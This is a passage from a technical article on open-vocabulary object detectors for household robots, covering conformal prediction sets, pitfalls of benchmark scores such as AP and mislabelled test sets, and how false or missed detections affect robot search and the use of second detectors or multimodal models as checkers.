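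$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1-p(y\mid x) \le \hat{s}\,\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee doesn't require CLIP to be well calibrated or even accurate. A bad model just produces larger sets. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, measured how large they have to be for CLIP. These are the average numbers of names needed for 90% coverage, with and without an extra step called Conf-OT:

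| Pictures | Names on the list | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with Conf-OT | Larger ViT-L/14 with Conf-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 37 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Scenes | 397 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Flowers | 102 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Aircraft types | 100 | 17.9 | 13.8 | 6.3 |

A robot could act on a set of two or three scene names, perhaps by taking a closer look or asking its user. It would learn little from a set of 14 aircraft types, except that CLIP can't identify the aircraft. That is still useful, because CLIP's single best guess comes with no such warning and is right for only 24% of the aircraft.

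Conf-OT adjusts the predictions for all the pictures together until the total for each name matches its frequency in the labelled collection. Most of its benefit depends on those frequencies. Across 15 datasets, it reduced the average set from 5.5 names to 4.4, but only to 5.3 when Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed every name was equally common.

The 90% is also an average over all pictures. With Conf-OT, coverage for individual names differed from 90% by an average of 9.5 points. For example, a robot's sets might contain the right name for nearly every mug but for only 75% of the tomatoes. Another way of building the sets reduced the average difference to 7.4 points but increased the average set size from 4.4 names to 7.6.

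### New places and unlisted objects

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that any of the 100 pictures could equally well have been the new one. This assumption fails when a robot moves to another home, where the light, the crockery and the camera's usual distance from the table are different. The new results may then mostly fall above the old cut-off, in which case the sets would contain the right name less than 90% of the time, with no sign of this in the output.

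For 90% coverage, CLIP's sets need an average of 2.8 names on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 14.8 on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each dataset. The cut-off from the photographs would almost certainly produce sets too small for 90% coverage on the sketches.

Changing the model's predictions can break the guarantee even when the pictures stay the same. After TransCLIP, a method that groups similar pictures, adjusted one CLIP model's predictions, sets designed to contain the right name 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. Training CLIP on the same labelled pictures used to set the cut-off causes a similar problem, because the model does better on those pictures than on new ones.

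A developer can restore the guarantee by labelling about a hundred pictures taken in the new home, showing different objects at different times of day. A hundred consecutive video frames of one mug contain hardly more information than a single picture, and they don't resemble what the robot will see next week.

Relabelling can't help with an object that isn't on the list, because the set can contain only listed names. If a tenth of the objects in a home are missing from the list and the sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is 81%. The size of the set is also an unreliable warning that an object is unlisted. CLIP may spread its probability over many names, which gives a large set, or an empty one if no name reaches the cut-off. But it may also put nearly all the probability on one listed name, as with the tomato, so that the set contains only that wrong name.

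Adding "something else" to the list is unlikely to solve this, for the same reason that CLIP handles "no tomato" badly. A separate test for presence, such as SAM 3's presence score or a sigmoid score with its own threshold, is more promising. The developer can set that threshold using pictures that contain none of the listed objects. The threshold will then work for unlisted objects that resemble the ones in those pictures, but may still fail on a fruit unlike any of them.

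## What benchmark scores do and do not show

Developers usually compare detectors by their published AP, but AP depends only on how detections rank by confidence, not on the confidence values to which a robot applies its threshold. If a programmer halved every score a detector returned, its AP would stay the same, but a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would lose nearly all its detections.

### One average over many classes

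Benchmarks calculate AP for each class separately and average the results, so a high AP doesn't mean one threshold suits every class. Suppose a detector finds every tomato with a score of at least 0.30 and every mug with a score of at least 0.80. Its false "tomato" boxes score below 0.20 and its false "mug" boxes score up to 0.60, so both classes have a perfect AP. But a threshold of 0.25 lets in the false mugs, and a threshold of 0.70 removes many tomatoes. A developer could set a separate threshold for each class name known in advance, but users can ask an open-vocabulary detector for anything.

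The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On LVIS, Carion and colleagues measured an AP of 45.5 for the version of OWLv2 partly trained on LVIS and 42.0 for LLMDet-L. On cgF1, which applies a single threshold, OWLv2 scored 30.2 and LLMDet-L 39.3, although each detector had the threshold that suited it best on this test. (cgF1 also penalises detections of absent objects more heavily, which may explain part of the reversal.)

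An average can also hide classes that a detector rarely finds. On DIOR, the 20-class set of aerial images, Dabaja and Celik measured an average AP of 11.67 for SAM 3 with text prompts. Airplanes scored 60.22 and stadiums 44.69, but 13 classes scored below 4, and the other seven contributed 94% of the summed AP.

### One name or the whole list

A published AP also depends on how the testers prompted the model. Carion and colleagues ran GLEE on video both with all the category names in one prompt and with one name at a time. On LV-VIS, a video benchmark with about 1,200 categories, its AP was 20.8 with all the names and 9.3 with single names. GLEE did better with the full list on six of seven public video benchmarks. On the seventh, which shows deep-sea animals, its tracking score was 6.8 with the full list and 22.9 with single names. A robot that searches for one object at a time could therefore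 get much worse or much better results than the published score suggests.

Leaving absent objects out of the prompts raises scores. SAM 3's AP rises slightly, from 56.4 to 58.8 on COCO and from 61.1 to 63.1 on ODinW13, when the test covers only objects that are present. In Thakur and Singhal's test, Grounding DINO's AP differed by 24 points between the two ways of prompting.

Published tables sometimes mix scores from different testing methods. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) found in *Roboflow100-VL* that the reported ODinW score of Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, came from prompts that named only the objects in each picture. Ordinary detection tests name every class in the dataset, so a reader can't compare that score directly with a detector's.

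### Credit for contradictory labels

Ordinary AP can reward a detector that puts every possible label on every object. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?*, illustrate this with a picture of a red car and a blue car. The detector finds both cars but can't tell the colours apart, so it returns a "red car" box and a "blue car" box for each. Suppose it gives them these scores:

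| | Labelled "red car" | Labelled "blue car" |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the red car | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Box on the blue car | 0.7 | 0.6 |

For both cars, the detector scores the wrong colour higher than the right one. The AP calculation for "red car" uses only the two "red car" boxes. The wrong box ranks first and the right one second, so half of the boxes are correct when the red car is found. AP is therefore 0.50 for "red car", and likewise for "blue car".

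Yao and colleagues also get 0.50, the lowest AP possible for this detector. If the correct box ranked first, AP would be 1, because a false box ranked after the last correct one doesn't lower AP. With random scores, the detector would average 0.75.

Their corrected measure, NMS-AP, applies non-maximum suppression across labels, much as Bianchi and colleagues did in their tests. It keeps only the highest-scoring box of all those that overlap an annotated object with an IoU above 0.5. In the example, this leaves "blue car" on the red car and "red car" on the blue one, and the score falls to 0.

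The correction matters most when the labels contradict one another. Yao and colleagues' OVDEval benchmark has about 20,000 images in nine parts. Most parts pair the true description of an object with false ones that differ in one respect, such as its colour, position or what someone is doing with it. The results for three detectors follow, with ordinary AP first and NMS-AP second. OmDet is the predecessor of OmDet-Turbo.

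| Part of OVDEval | GLIP | Grounding DINO | OmDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (COCO) | 51.3 → 48.9 | 55.3 → 52.5 | 57.5 → 54.7 |
| Colour | 6.7 → 3.7 | 12.4 → 9.4 | 24.6 → 22.9 |
| Material | 15.9 → 7.4 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 22.6 → 16.3 |
| Position | 48.1 → 30.9 | 77.4 → 67.5 | 47.8 → 21.2 |
| Relationship | 33.2 → 10.0 | 35.3 → 10.7 | 52.0 → 42.0 |
| Negation | 51.8 → 29.3 | 67.3 → 52.5 | 55.9 → 35.1 |

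Correcting for conflicting labels on the same object hardly changes scores on COCO, since a detector rarely labels an object both "dog" and "bus". On relationships, the correction lowers Grounding DINO's score by 70%. In one image from the negation subset, GLIP labels the same cat both "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting".

Even the corrected negation scores make detectors look better at handling negation than they are. Each picture in the test has one true description and about one false one, so a detector that found every object and guessed between the two descriptions would be right half the time. Grounding DINO's score of 52.5 is therefore weak evidence that it understands "not".

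Training data probably explains some of the differences between detectors. Yao and colleagues point out that Grounding DINO, which scores highest on position, was trained on descriptions such as "the man on the left", and OmDet, which scores highest on relationships, was trained on pictures of people interacting with objects. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the table is better evidence about the measure than about current detectors.

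A robot can't use NMS-AP to clean up its own detections, because the method needs the annotations to determine which boxes should compete. Without them, the robot would have to let all overlapping boxes compete, which might remove the detection of a mug in front of a bowl. Overlaps between real objects, such as a rider on a motorcycle, may also account for some of the small drop on COCO.

### Sketches, cartoons and paintings

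COCO-O tests whether a detector recognises COCO's categories when they look different. It replaces ordinary photographs with sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and scenes in bad weather. The AP figures are from Carion and colleagues:

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | 111% |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | 52% |
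| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 35.3 | 77% |
| Grounding DINO-B | 52.5 | 45.5 | 87% |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 49.8 | 90% |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 99% |

SAM 3 leads LLMDet-L by less than one point on COCO but by six on COCO-O, which includes drawings, so COCO scores alone don't show most of the difference between them. SAM 3 may have had more exposure to drawings than the other models, since its training images came from 15 varied collections.

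The two versions of OWLv2 show that a better benchmark score can come with worse results elsewhere. One version was trained on LVIS, which uses COCO's photographs, so its training pictures were similar to COCO's. It scores 8 points higher than the ordinary version on COCO but 18 points lower on COCO-O. The ordinary version's score rises on COCO-O, which suggests that those pictures are easier in some ways, perhaps because they contain fewer small objects. SAM 3's nearly equal scores therefore don't prove that changes in style have no effect on it.

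### From rabbits to X-rays

SAM 3 scores 61.0 AP on ODinW13 but only 15.2 on RF100-VL, without training on either. Both benchmarks draw on Roboflow Universe, a website where people share datasets they made for practical tasks. The scores differ mainly because the benchmark builders chose different datasets from it.

Many of the datasets in ODinW13 show things that are common in web photographs. SAM 3 scores 89.6 on mushrooms, 80.9 on rabbits and 74.6 on packages, but only 29.3 on potholes and 20.9 on maritime scenes photographed from a drone.

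RF100-VL has 100 datasets with 564 classes and about 164,000 images. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately removed datasets of common objects and looked for ones that a class name alone wouldn't solve. Some labels are acronyms, such as "DIP" and "MCP" (presumably finger joints). Others depend on context, like "block" and "set" in volleyball, or name a material, such as "soft plastic". The images include X-rays and thermal pictures. SAM 3's AP varies a great deal between the groups of datasets:

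| Kind of images | No extra training | Ten examples per class | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| Plants and animals | 23.9 | 39.6 | 60.1 |
| Other | 17.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| Sports | 15.6 | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| Documents | 12.9 | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| Industrial | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Medical | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 |
| Average of all 100 datasets | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 |

Carion and colleagues report 15.7 for Grounding DINO, slightly above SAM 3's score, and label the model as the small "T" version. That label may be wrong, since Robicheaux and colleagues got a similar score, about 16, apparently with a larger related model. Either way, SAM 3 has no lead here, whereas it leads by about 11 points on ODinW13.

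Carion and colleagues blame the low score on specialised label names. Many of the names do give a detector little information about what to look for, and SAM 3 improves quickly once it has a few labelled examples. But the examples teach a detector what an object looks like as well as what its name means, so the improvement doesn't show whether the main problem was unfamiliar names or unfamiliar objects.

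Better wording doesn't clearly solve the problem. Robicheaux and colleagues wrote instructions explaining each dataset's classes, like those given to human annotators. Qwen2.5-VL did better with them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably worse. This is only a partial test, because both are multimodal language models and may be bad at using long instructions when they draw boxes. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 only with the original labels. Running it again with "finger joint" in place of an acronym would show how much of the gap comes from the names.

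### Plain names seen from above

In Dabaja and Celik's aerial test, SAM 3 misses nearly all the objects in DIOR, although their labels are ordinary words such as "airport", "bridge" and "windmill". This suggests that unusual names only partly explain missed detections, and that an unfamiliar view of a common object can also cause them.

Dabaja and Celik also prompted SAM 3 with an example instead of a name. For each class in a picture, they drew a box around one randomly chosen object of that class, and the model had to find all the objects like it. They repeated this seven times with different random choices. Average AP rose from 11.67 to 67.35, and it varied very little between the runs. These are some of the classes:

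| Class | Name only | Example box only |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 60.22 | 66.49 |
| Vehicle | 17.55 | 33.91 |
| Ship | 14.45 | 50.33 |
| Bridge | 1.32 | 39.03 |
| Windmill | 0.74 | 30.86 |
| Baseball field | 0.01 | 78.32 |
| Airport | 0 | 92.43 |

Dabaja and Celik conclude that SAM 3 can locate these objects but often can't connect them with their names. The gains for ships and vehicles support this, but the gain for airports is much weaker evidence because the object used as the example also counts towards the score. If a picture has only one airport and the prompt is a box around it, the prompt already gives the airport's location.

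The results on iSAID, a more crowded set of aerial pictures, are consistent with this objection. DIOR has about 8 annotated objects per picture and iSAID has more than 200, so one example reveals much less of the answer. The example box raised AP on iSAID from 11.85 to 32.81, a large gain but less than half the gain on DIOR. The iSAID test scores masks instead of boxes, which may also affect the comparison. A robot that hasn't yet found a tomato in a picture couldn't use this method to find one, because the example has to come from the same picture.

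Small size doesn't explain the failures with text either. Even for large objects on DIOR, the average AP with names alone was only 18.82.

Other detectors did worse than SAM 3 on DIOR with text prompts. The OWLv2 version partly trained on LVIS reached 9.40 AP, Grounding DINO-B 2.31 and the large YOLO-World 1.18. Grounding DINO roughly ties with SAM 3 on RF100-VL but has a fifth of its AP on DIOR. SAM 3 scores twice as high on RF100-VL's aerial datasets as on DIOR. A developer who wants a detector for drone pictures therefore needs to test it on pictures from the drone rather than rely on either benchmark.

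### When the answer key is wrong

Some tests of hallucinated objects count correct detections as errors. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used set of 1,852 images that were supposed to contain none of the categories the detector was trained to detect. The test treats every detection on these images as a hallucination. But 104 of the images did contain objects from those categories, such as cars, and these accounted for about 13% of all detections.

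The detectors in this test, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, have fixed categories, so the test's error rates don't apply to open-vocabulary detectors. But the labelling mistake could affect either kind, and it penalises good detectors most. If the images contained 200 unlabelled cars, a detector that found 90% of them would have 180 correct detections counted as errors, while one that found half would have 100.

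Many published results from this test are for an extra filter meant to remove false detections. Researchers set the filter to keep 95% of the detections on ordinary images, then report what share of the detections on the supposedly object-free images pass it. Wu and colleagues estimate that mislabelled images raised this rate by 9.85 percentage points for detectors trained on the VOC categories and by 5.58 points for those trained on driving scenes. They found the mislabelled objects with another detector and didn't check every image by hand, so their corrections are approximate.

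Detectors still hallucinate objects after the mislabelled images are removed. Wu and colleagues built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, and a YOLO model trained on VOC still returned 946 detections on the set with objects that resemble the known categories. The new sets could even be too easy, because the researchers used an open-vocabulary detector, YOLOE, to remove images that seemed to contain known objects. If YOLOE detected a car where there was none, they lost an image that might have caused the same mistake in other detectors.

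Label errors matter more when the permitted error rate is low. The LVIS test by Ruis and colleagues used lists of absent classes that annotators had confirmed, which should make mistakes less common. But its strictest limit allowed only one false box per hundred absent prompts. If one in 200 of the "absent" labels were wrong, a detector that found every unlisted object would use up half its allowance on correct detections. The low scores at that limit may make the fault look slightly worse than it is, but label errors can't easily explain why some detectors returned more than two boxes per absent prompt.

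### Evidence from deployed systems

No one seems to have published error rates for open-vocabulary detectors in everyday commercial use. The failures researchers have documented come from trials such as OK-Robot and CLIP-Fields, where a research team chose the rooms and requests. Accident reports on self-driving cars are not a substitute, because those cars' detectors have generally worked from a fixed list of road users.

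The nearest substitute is a test on pictures from similar cameras. Meta's benchmark for SAM 3 includes images from DROID, a collection of recordings of robot arms at work, and from Ego4D, which people filmed with cameras worn on their heads. On the question of whether the prompted object was present, Carion and colleagues measured these correlations with the right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing:

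| Model | DROID | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.10 | 0.08 |

SAM 3 averaged 0.82 on the main part of the benchmark, so it did somewhat worse on the robot recordings and much worse on footage from head-worn cameras. The test phrases came from Meta's annotation process, and many were deliberately confusing, so these scores don't show how often a robot would fail when its owner asks for a mug.

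A company with robots in people's homes could measure its detector's errors from its own logs, with its customers' permission. Reviewers could count the wrong boxes by checking the ones the detector returned, but to find missed objects they would also have to look at frames where it returned nothing. If they checked only 300 unrelated frames without the requested object and found no false box, the company could be 95% confident that the detector returned false boxes on fewer than 1% of such frames.

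## What happens when an agent acts on a wrong detection

Even if a detector returns false boxes on fewer than 1% of frames, a robot that processes hundreds of frames while searching for a tomato will probably act on a false box. The damage depends on what the planner receives along with the detection and on whether anything later in the task reveals the mistake.

### What the planner receives

The planner in Sun and colleagues' simulated household robot receives a list of what is in the room, such as a bed, a pillow on the bed, a cabinet and a sofa. The detector's threshold is 60 points, and a pillow that scored 61 looks the same on this list as one that scored 99.

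Newer systems give the planner more detail about each object, but no more information about how certain the detection is. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation system whose perception module writes a short text for each frame, naming the objects in view, marking whether the goal is visible as "true" or "false", and giving the distance as a range such as 0.5 to 1 m. *Closed-Loop Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4V* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes COME-robot, which keeps a map with each object's category, location, 3D shape and a description. In both systems, the planner receives an uncertain detection of a tomato in the same form as a certain one.

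How soon an error is noticed depends on its type. If the detector in a robot fetching a tomato hallucinates one on a bare worktop, the gripper closes on nothing, and a sensor in its fingers can register that. If the detector labels an apple "tomato", the robot picks up and delivers the apple without a problem, and the user is the first to notice the error. If the detector misses a real tomato, nothing signals the error. The robot leaves the kitchen and may mark it as searched, in which case it won't come back.

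### Fifty views of a home

Suppose a detector has a 2% chance of reporting a tomato in a view that doesn't contain one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ such views is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm chance per view. For 50 views, this gives 64%.

If a second check on each detection removes 80% of the false alarms, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.4% per view and 18% over 50 views. But the check also rejects some real tomatoes. If the detector finds 90% of them and the check rejects a tenth of those, recall falls to 81%.

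Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the length of the search. Suppose the robot goes to the first box it accepts, and gets one look at the tomato after $n$ views without it. With a recall of $r$, it succeeds with probability $r(1-f)^n$:

| Views before the tomato | Detector alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 60% | 75% |
| 49 | 33% | 67% |

In a short search, the check slightly lowers the robot's chance of success. It starts to help at about seven views, and in the longest search it doubles that chance. A developer who tests a checker only on pictures of the target would see just the loss of recall.

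Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so real views aren't independent. Suppose the 50 views come from ten places, with five almost identical frames from each, and the detector makes the same mistake in all five or in none. The robot then has ten chances of a false alarm instead of 50, and the probability of at least one falls from 64% to 18%. Each search still produces one false box on average, but the false boxes now come in runs of five.

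These runs defeat the common safeguard of accepting an object only if it appears in two frames in a row. This rule would cut the 64% risk to about 2% if errors were independent, but when they come in runs of five, it removes none of them and the risk stays at 18%. Correlation can weaken a second check in the same way. The 80% in the example is an average, and a check that easily catches a dog labeled as a tractor may catch very few mix-ups between apples and tomatoes.

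### How searches fail in simulated homes

HM3D-OVON is a standard test of this kind of search. A simulated robot starts in a 3D scan of an unfamiliar home and receives the name of an object, such as a towel. It has to find one and stop beside it within 500 actions. In the hardest part of the test, none of the names were used as goals during training.

In Liu and colleagues' StopWatch system, one model writes the text about each frame, and a second model reads it and chooses the next move. The first is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small multimodal language model, rather than an open-vocabulary detector, so its error rates don't carry over to Grounding DINO or SAM 3. Detectors could also fill in the list of objects, but Liu and colleagues report that the detectors' less accurate predictions confused the second model.

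StopWatch succeeded in 1,606 of 2,309 searches, or 69.6%. To explain the other 703, the researchers compared the perception module's text with the annotations at the moment that decided each outcome:

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after reporting a goal that was not in view | 241 | 34% |
| Stopped too early because the goal seemed closer than it was | 183 | 26% |
| Came right up to the goal but did not report it | 62 | 9% |
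| Failed although the perception module was right | 90 | 13% |
| Ran out of actions without getting near the goal | 94 | 13% |
| Other | 33 | 5% |

Wrong reports about whether the goal was visible therefore account for 43% of the failures, and wrong distances for 26%. In one search for a book, the perception module reported a book less than half a metre away when there was none in view. The robot stopped 13.2 m from the nearest real book.

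The counting rules exaggerate the difference between false alarms and misses in the table, where false alarms look about four times as harmful. A miss counts only if the robot had already come within 0.25 m of a good viewing position. If the robot overlooked a book from across the first room and later stopped at an imaginary one, the failure counts as a false alarm. The perception module missed the goal in 22% of the frames where it was visible.

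A second experiment gives firmer evidence because it changes only the perception module's text. When the researchers corrected the distances of goals that the module had rightly reported, success rose from 69.6% to 78.6%. Correcting the list of objects as well raised it to 91.6%. Perception errors therefore accounted for 22 of the about 30 percentage points between the system's original success rate and a perfect score. Distance errors may account for less on a robot with a depth camera, since StopWatch estimates distance from ordinary colour pictures.

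Errors in the HM3D-OVON test had hidden some of this. The official scoring accepts only the exact name in the annotations, so a robot asked for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". Other objects had no label or a wrong one. Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 raw names into 540 classes and dropped the searches affected by wrong labels, about a quarter of the total. A program that searched using the true annotations then scored 96%, compared with 72% under the official rules. Published scores on the test therefore include many correct finds marked as failures.

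### What happens on other tasks

The share of failures caused by perception errors varies widely with the task. In 110 failed runs with GPT-4o controlling simulated robots, perception errors caused 33% of the failures when the model had to position a gripper, but only 4% when it had to plan household chores. GPT-4o did about as well on the chores without any pictures, so the 4% figure is little evidence that its perception was good. In the gripper tasks, most of the perception errors were failures to recognise something, even though the pictures had boxes drawn around the objects. Removing the boxes lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the basic tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%.

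Tests on real robots are much smaller. Zhi and colleagues ran COME-robot in a furnished bedroom, where it moved cups and toys between tables, a bed and a sofa. GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, planned each step and checked pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot completed 13 of 20 such tasks. The researchers also counted individual failures and recorded whether the robot made a new plan afterwards. These are the perception errors, with failed grasps for comparison:

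| Failure | Total | Ended the task directly | Robot made a new plan | New plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed detection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error in the visual check | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed grasp | 24 | 1 | 23 | 17 |

The robot made a new plan after 23 of 24 failed grasps, but after only seven of 13 perception errors. All seven of those new plans worked, and the other six errors ended the task. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea of a silent error. An empty gripper is easy to see in a picture, so the robot has a reason to try again, whereas a wrong name gives it none.

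### Looking again from another place

The easiest way for an agent to check a detection is to look again. If one view in 50 contains the tomato, a detector with the same 2% false-alarm rate and 90% recall will report about 18 real tomatoes and 20 false ones in 1,000 views. A single detection is therefore right slightly less than half the time.

If the robot drives to a new position and the detector's errors there are independent of the first ones, it detects 16 of the 18 real tomatoes again and repeats hardly any of the false detections. An object detected as a tomato both times is then a real one about 98% of the time. But if the false detections come from apples, and an apple mistaken for a tomato once has a 60% chance of being mistaken for one again, about 12 apples are also detected twice. In that case, only 58% of the objects detected twice are tomatoes.

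The robot should therefore choose a view that changes whatever caused the error. Moving closer helps if the object was small or the picture noisy, and moving to the side helps if a reflection or an odd angle caused the error. Taking another frame from the same spot changes almost nothing, and no viewpoint will help if the detector can't distinguish a tomato from a red apple.

I found no experiment that isolates the effect of a new viewpoint on false detections. COME-robot takes close-up pictures of possible targets, and if a target is missing or out of reach, it drives to another position and looks again. But its recoveries also depended on GPT-4V's reasoning and on repeated attempts to grasp, so we can't tell from them how much the extra views contributed.

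### Asking a second detector

A robot that can't move can run another detector on the same picture. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, used this method to find false statements in image captions. They ran Grounding DINO and YOLO-World on each image to check for every object the caption mentioned. They counted an object as real if both detectors found it, hallucinated if neither did, and uncertain if only one did. They ignored the uncertain objects. They report better results with two detectors than with one.

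Requiring two detectors to agree helps less when they often make the same mistakes. Suppose one has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the other 2%. If their errors are independent, they agree on a false object in 0.1% of views. If the second raises false alarms only where the first does, they agree on a false object in 2% of views, the same rate as the second detector alone. Requiring agreement also lowers recall. Two detectors that find 80% and 70% of the tomatoes would agree on 56% of them if their misses are independent.

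Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are a sensible pair because they combine text and image in different ways. When Grounding DINO draws a "tractor" box on a golden retriever, YOLO-World usually won't. But Ruis and colleagues found that late-interaction detectors also confuse similar objects, so requiring both models to agree should remove most of the bizarre false detections and fewer of the plausible ones.

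Peng and colleagues used the method to prepare training data, where discarding uncertain cases does little harm because more captions are always available. A robot that needs the only tomato in the kitchen can't discard an uncertain detection of it. It could instead treat disagreement between the detectors as a warning of a possible error that would otherwise go unnoticed, and only then take the time to look from a second viewpoint or ask the user.

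### Asking a multimodal model to check

A multimodal language model can check a detector's output against the picture. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 214 outputs from their simulated robot's detector, a fine-tuned Mask R-CNN with fixed categories. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each received the picture, the robot's current task and the detector's output, and had to accept or reject the output. They were supposed to accept it if its only mistakes didn't matter for the task.

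The researchers tested four versions of the prompt, each with and without a request to reason step by step. One version gave no warning, one warned that the detector could be wrong, one added the detector's raw confidence scores, and one listed typical mistakes. F1 ranged from 56 to 69 out of 100, and the version with raw confidence scores had the lowest F1 for both models, with or without the reasoning. This may be because the checker had to apply the 60-point threshold itself to work out which objects the robot would keep.

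These F1 scores are less impressive than they seem, because a checker that rejected everything would reach an F1 of 67 on rejections if half the outputs deserved rejection. The models did reject too much. They were better at judging outputs with many mistakes, but often rejected outputs with no mistakes or only harmless ones.

Warning the model that its tool could be wrong helped much more in a companion experiment with a broken calculator. The warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. The same kind of warning about the object detector changed GPT-4o's F1 by at most one point. A likely explanation is that a language model can redo simple sums once it has a reason to, but it can't check for a tomato unless it sees the picture well enough.

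These models are now old, and the best recent evidence on checkers comes from a related task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell from recordings if each of 2,197 attempts by robot arms had succeeded. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly work, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching.

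A robot could use the kind of judgement this test measures after it has fetched something, although the test doesn't measure how well the models check a detector's boxes. Navasardyan and colleagues went through a sample of the errors by hand and found that the models mostly caught cases where a robot had handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed slipped grips and objects released in the wrong place. The researchers present this as an impression from examples, not a count. If it holds up, a final check would catch many wrong categories, although only after the robot had made the trip.

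Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning also suggests a bias towards "success" when the visual evidence is unclear. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other cameras showed them on the table. The model had all three views and still answered "success".

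The 2024 checkers tended to reject wrongly and Gemma tended to accept wrongly, so a developer has to measure both kinds of error, which overall accuracy can hide. RoboFAC, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test where labelling every attempt a failure would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced set in FailBench, it labelled 28 of 30 successful attempts as failures. All five specialised models scored below the general models they were built from, though two of them only barely.

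Combining several checkers helped little. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 0.83. Cropping the recording to the area that decided the outcome helped Gemini 3 Flash slightly more, raising its score from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A detector's box already marks such an area, so sending the checker an enlarged crop along with the full picture is easy to try.

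### A language model that calls SAM 3 in a loop

A checker that can only accept or reject detections can't recover a missed tomato. In SAM 3 Agent, which Carion and colleagues describe in the same paper as SAM 3, a language model turns the user's request into a short phrase and sends it to SAM 3. The language model then looks at the returned masks and accepts them, rejects them or tries another phrase. If SAM 3 finds nothing for "see-through object", the language model can try "glass".

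Each new phrase also adds a chance of a false match. If each phrase has an independent 2% chance of one, five phrases have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one. The loop relies on the language model to reject bad masks. The fine-tuned checkers in Meta's tests did this well enough to close much of the gap between SAM 3 and people, but a general model may miss more of them, like the one that accepted the "toy tiger" mask.

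### Replacing the detector

If a multimodal model can check a detector, it could also do the detector's job. StopWatch already works this way, and most of its failures still came from perception. Liu and colleagues also tried larger models in place of their own, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. To compare how well the models recognised objects, they corrected the distance whenever a model had rightly reported the goal:

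| Perception model | Reported the goal when visible | Successful searches | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without fine-tuning | 83% | 66.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned for StopWatch | 78% | 78.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 72.9% | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 81.4% | 9.3 |
| True annotations | not applicable | 91.1% | not applicable |

GPT-6 Luna and the original Qwen model found more of the visible goals than the fine-tuned model did but completed fewer searches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to false positives, and the 50-view calculation shows why these matter so much in a long search. Astra almost never missed a goal it had reached, and it did nearly as well with small objects as with large ones. With Astra, the robot still scored about ten points lower than it did with the true annotations.

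Astra is also slow. A 200-step search would take 31 minutes on the faster of the two Amazon services the researchers used to run it, compared with a little over three minutes for the fine-tuned model.

When perception and planning were combined in a single fine-tuned model that wrote the description and chose the next move, it succeeded in 50.7% of searches, compared with 69.6% for the two separate models. It also reported the goal less often when the goal was visible.

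*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 multimodal models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about robots, web pages, games, first-person videos and navigation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, with 58.5% overall and 52.5% on robotics. GPT-6 Astra was not tested. The researchers kept only difficult questions, so these scores don't show how often a model would fail at ordinary requests.

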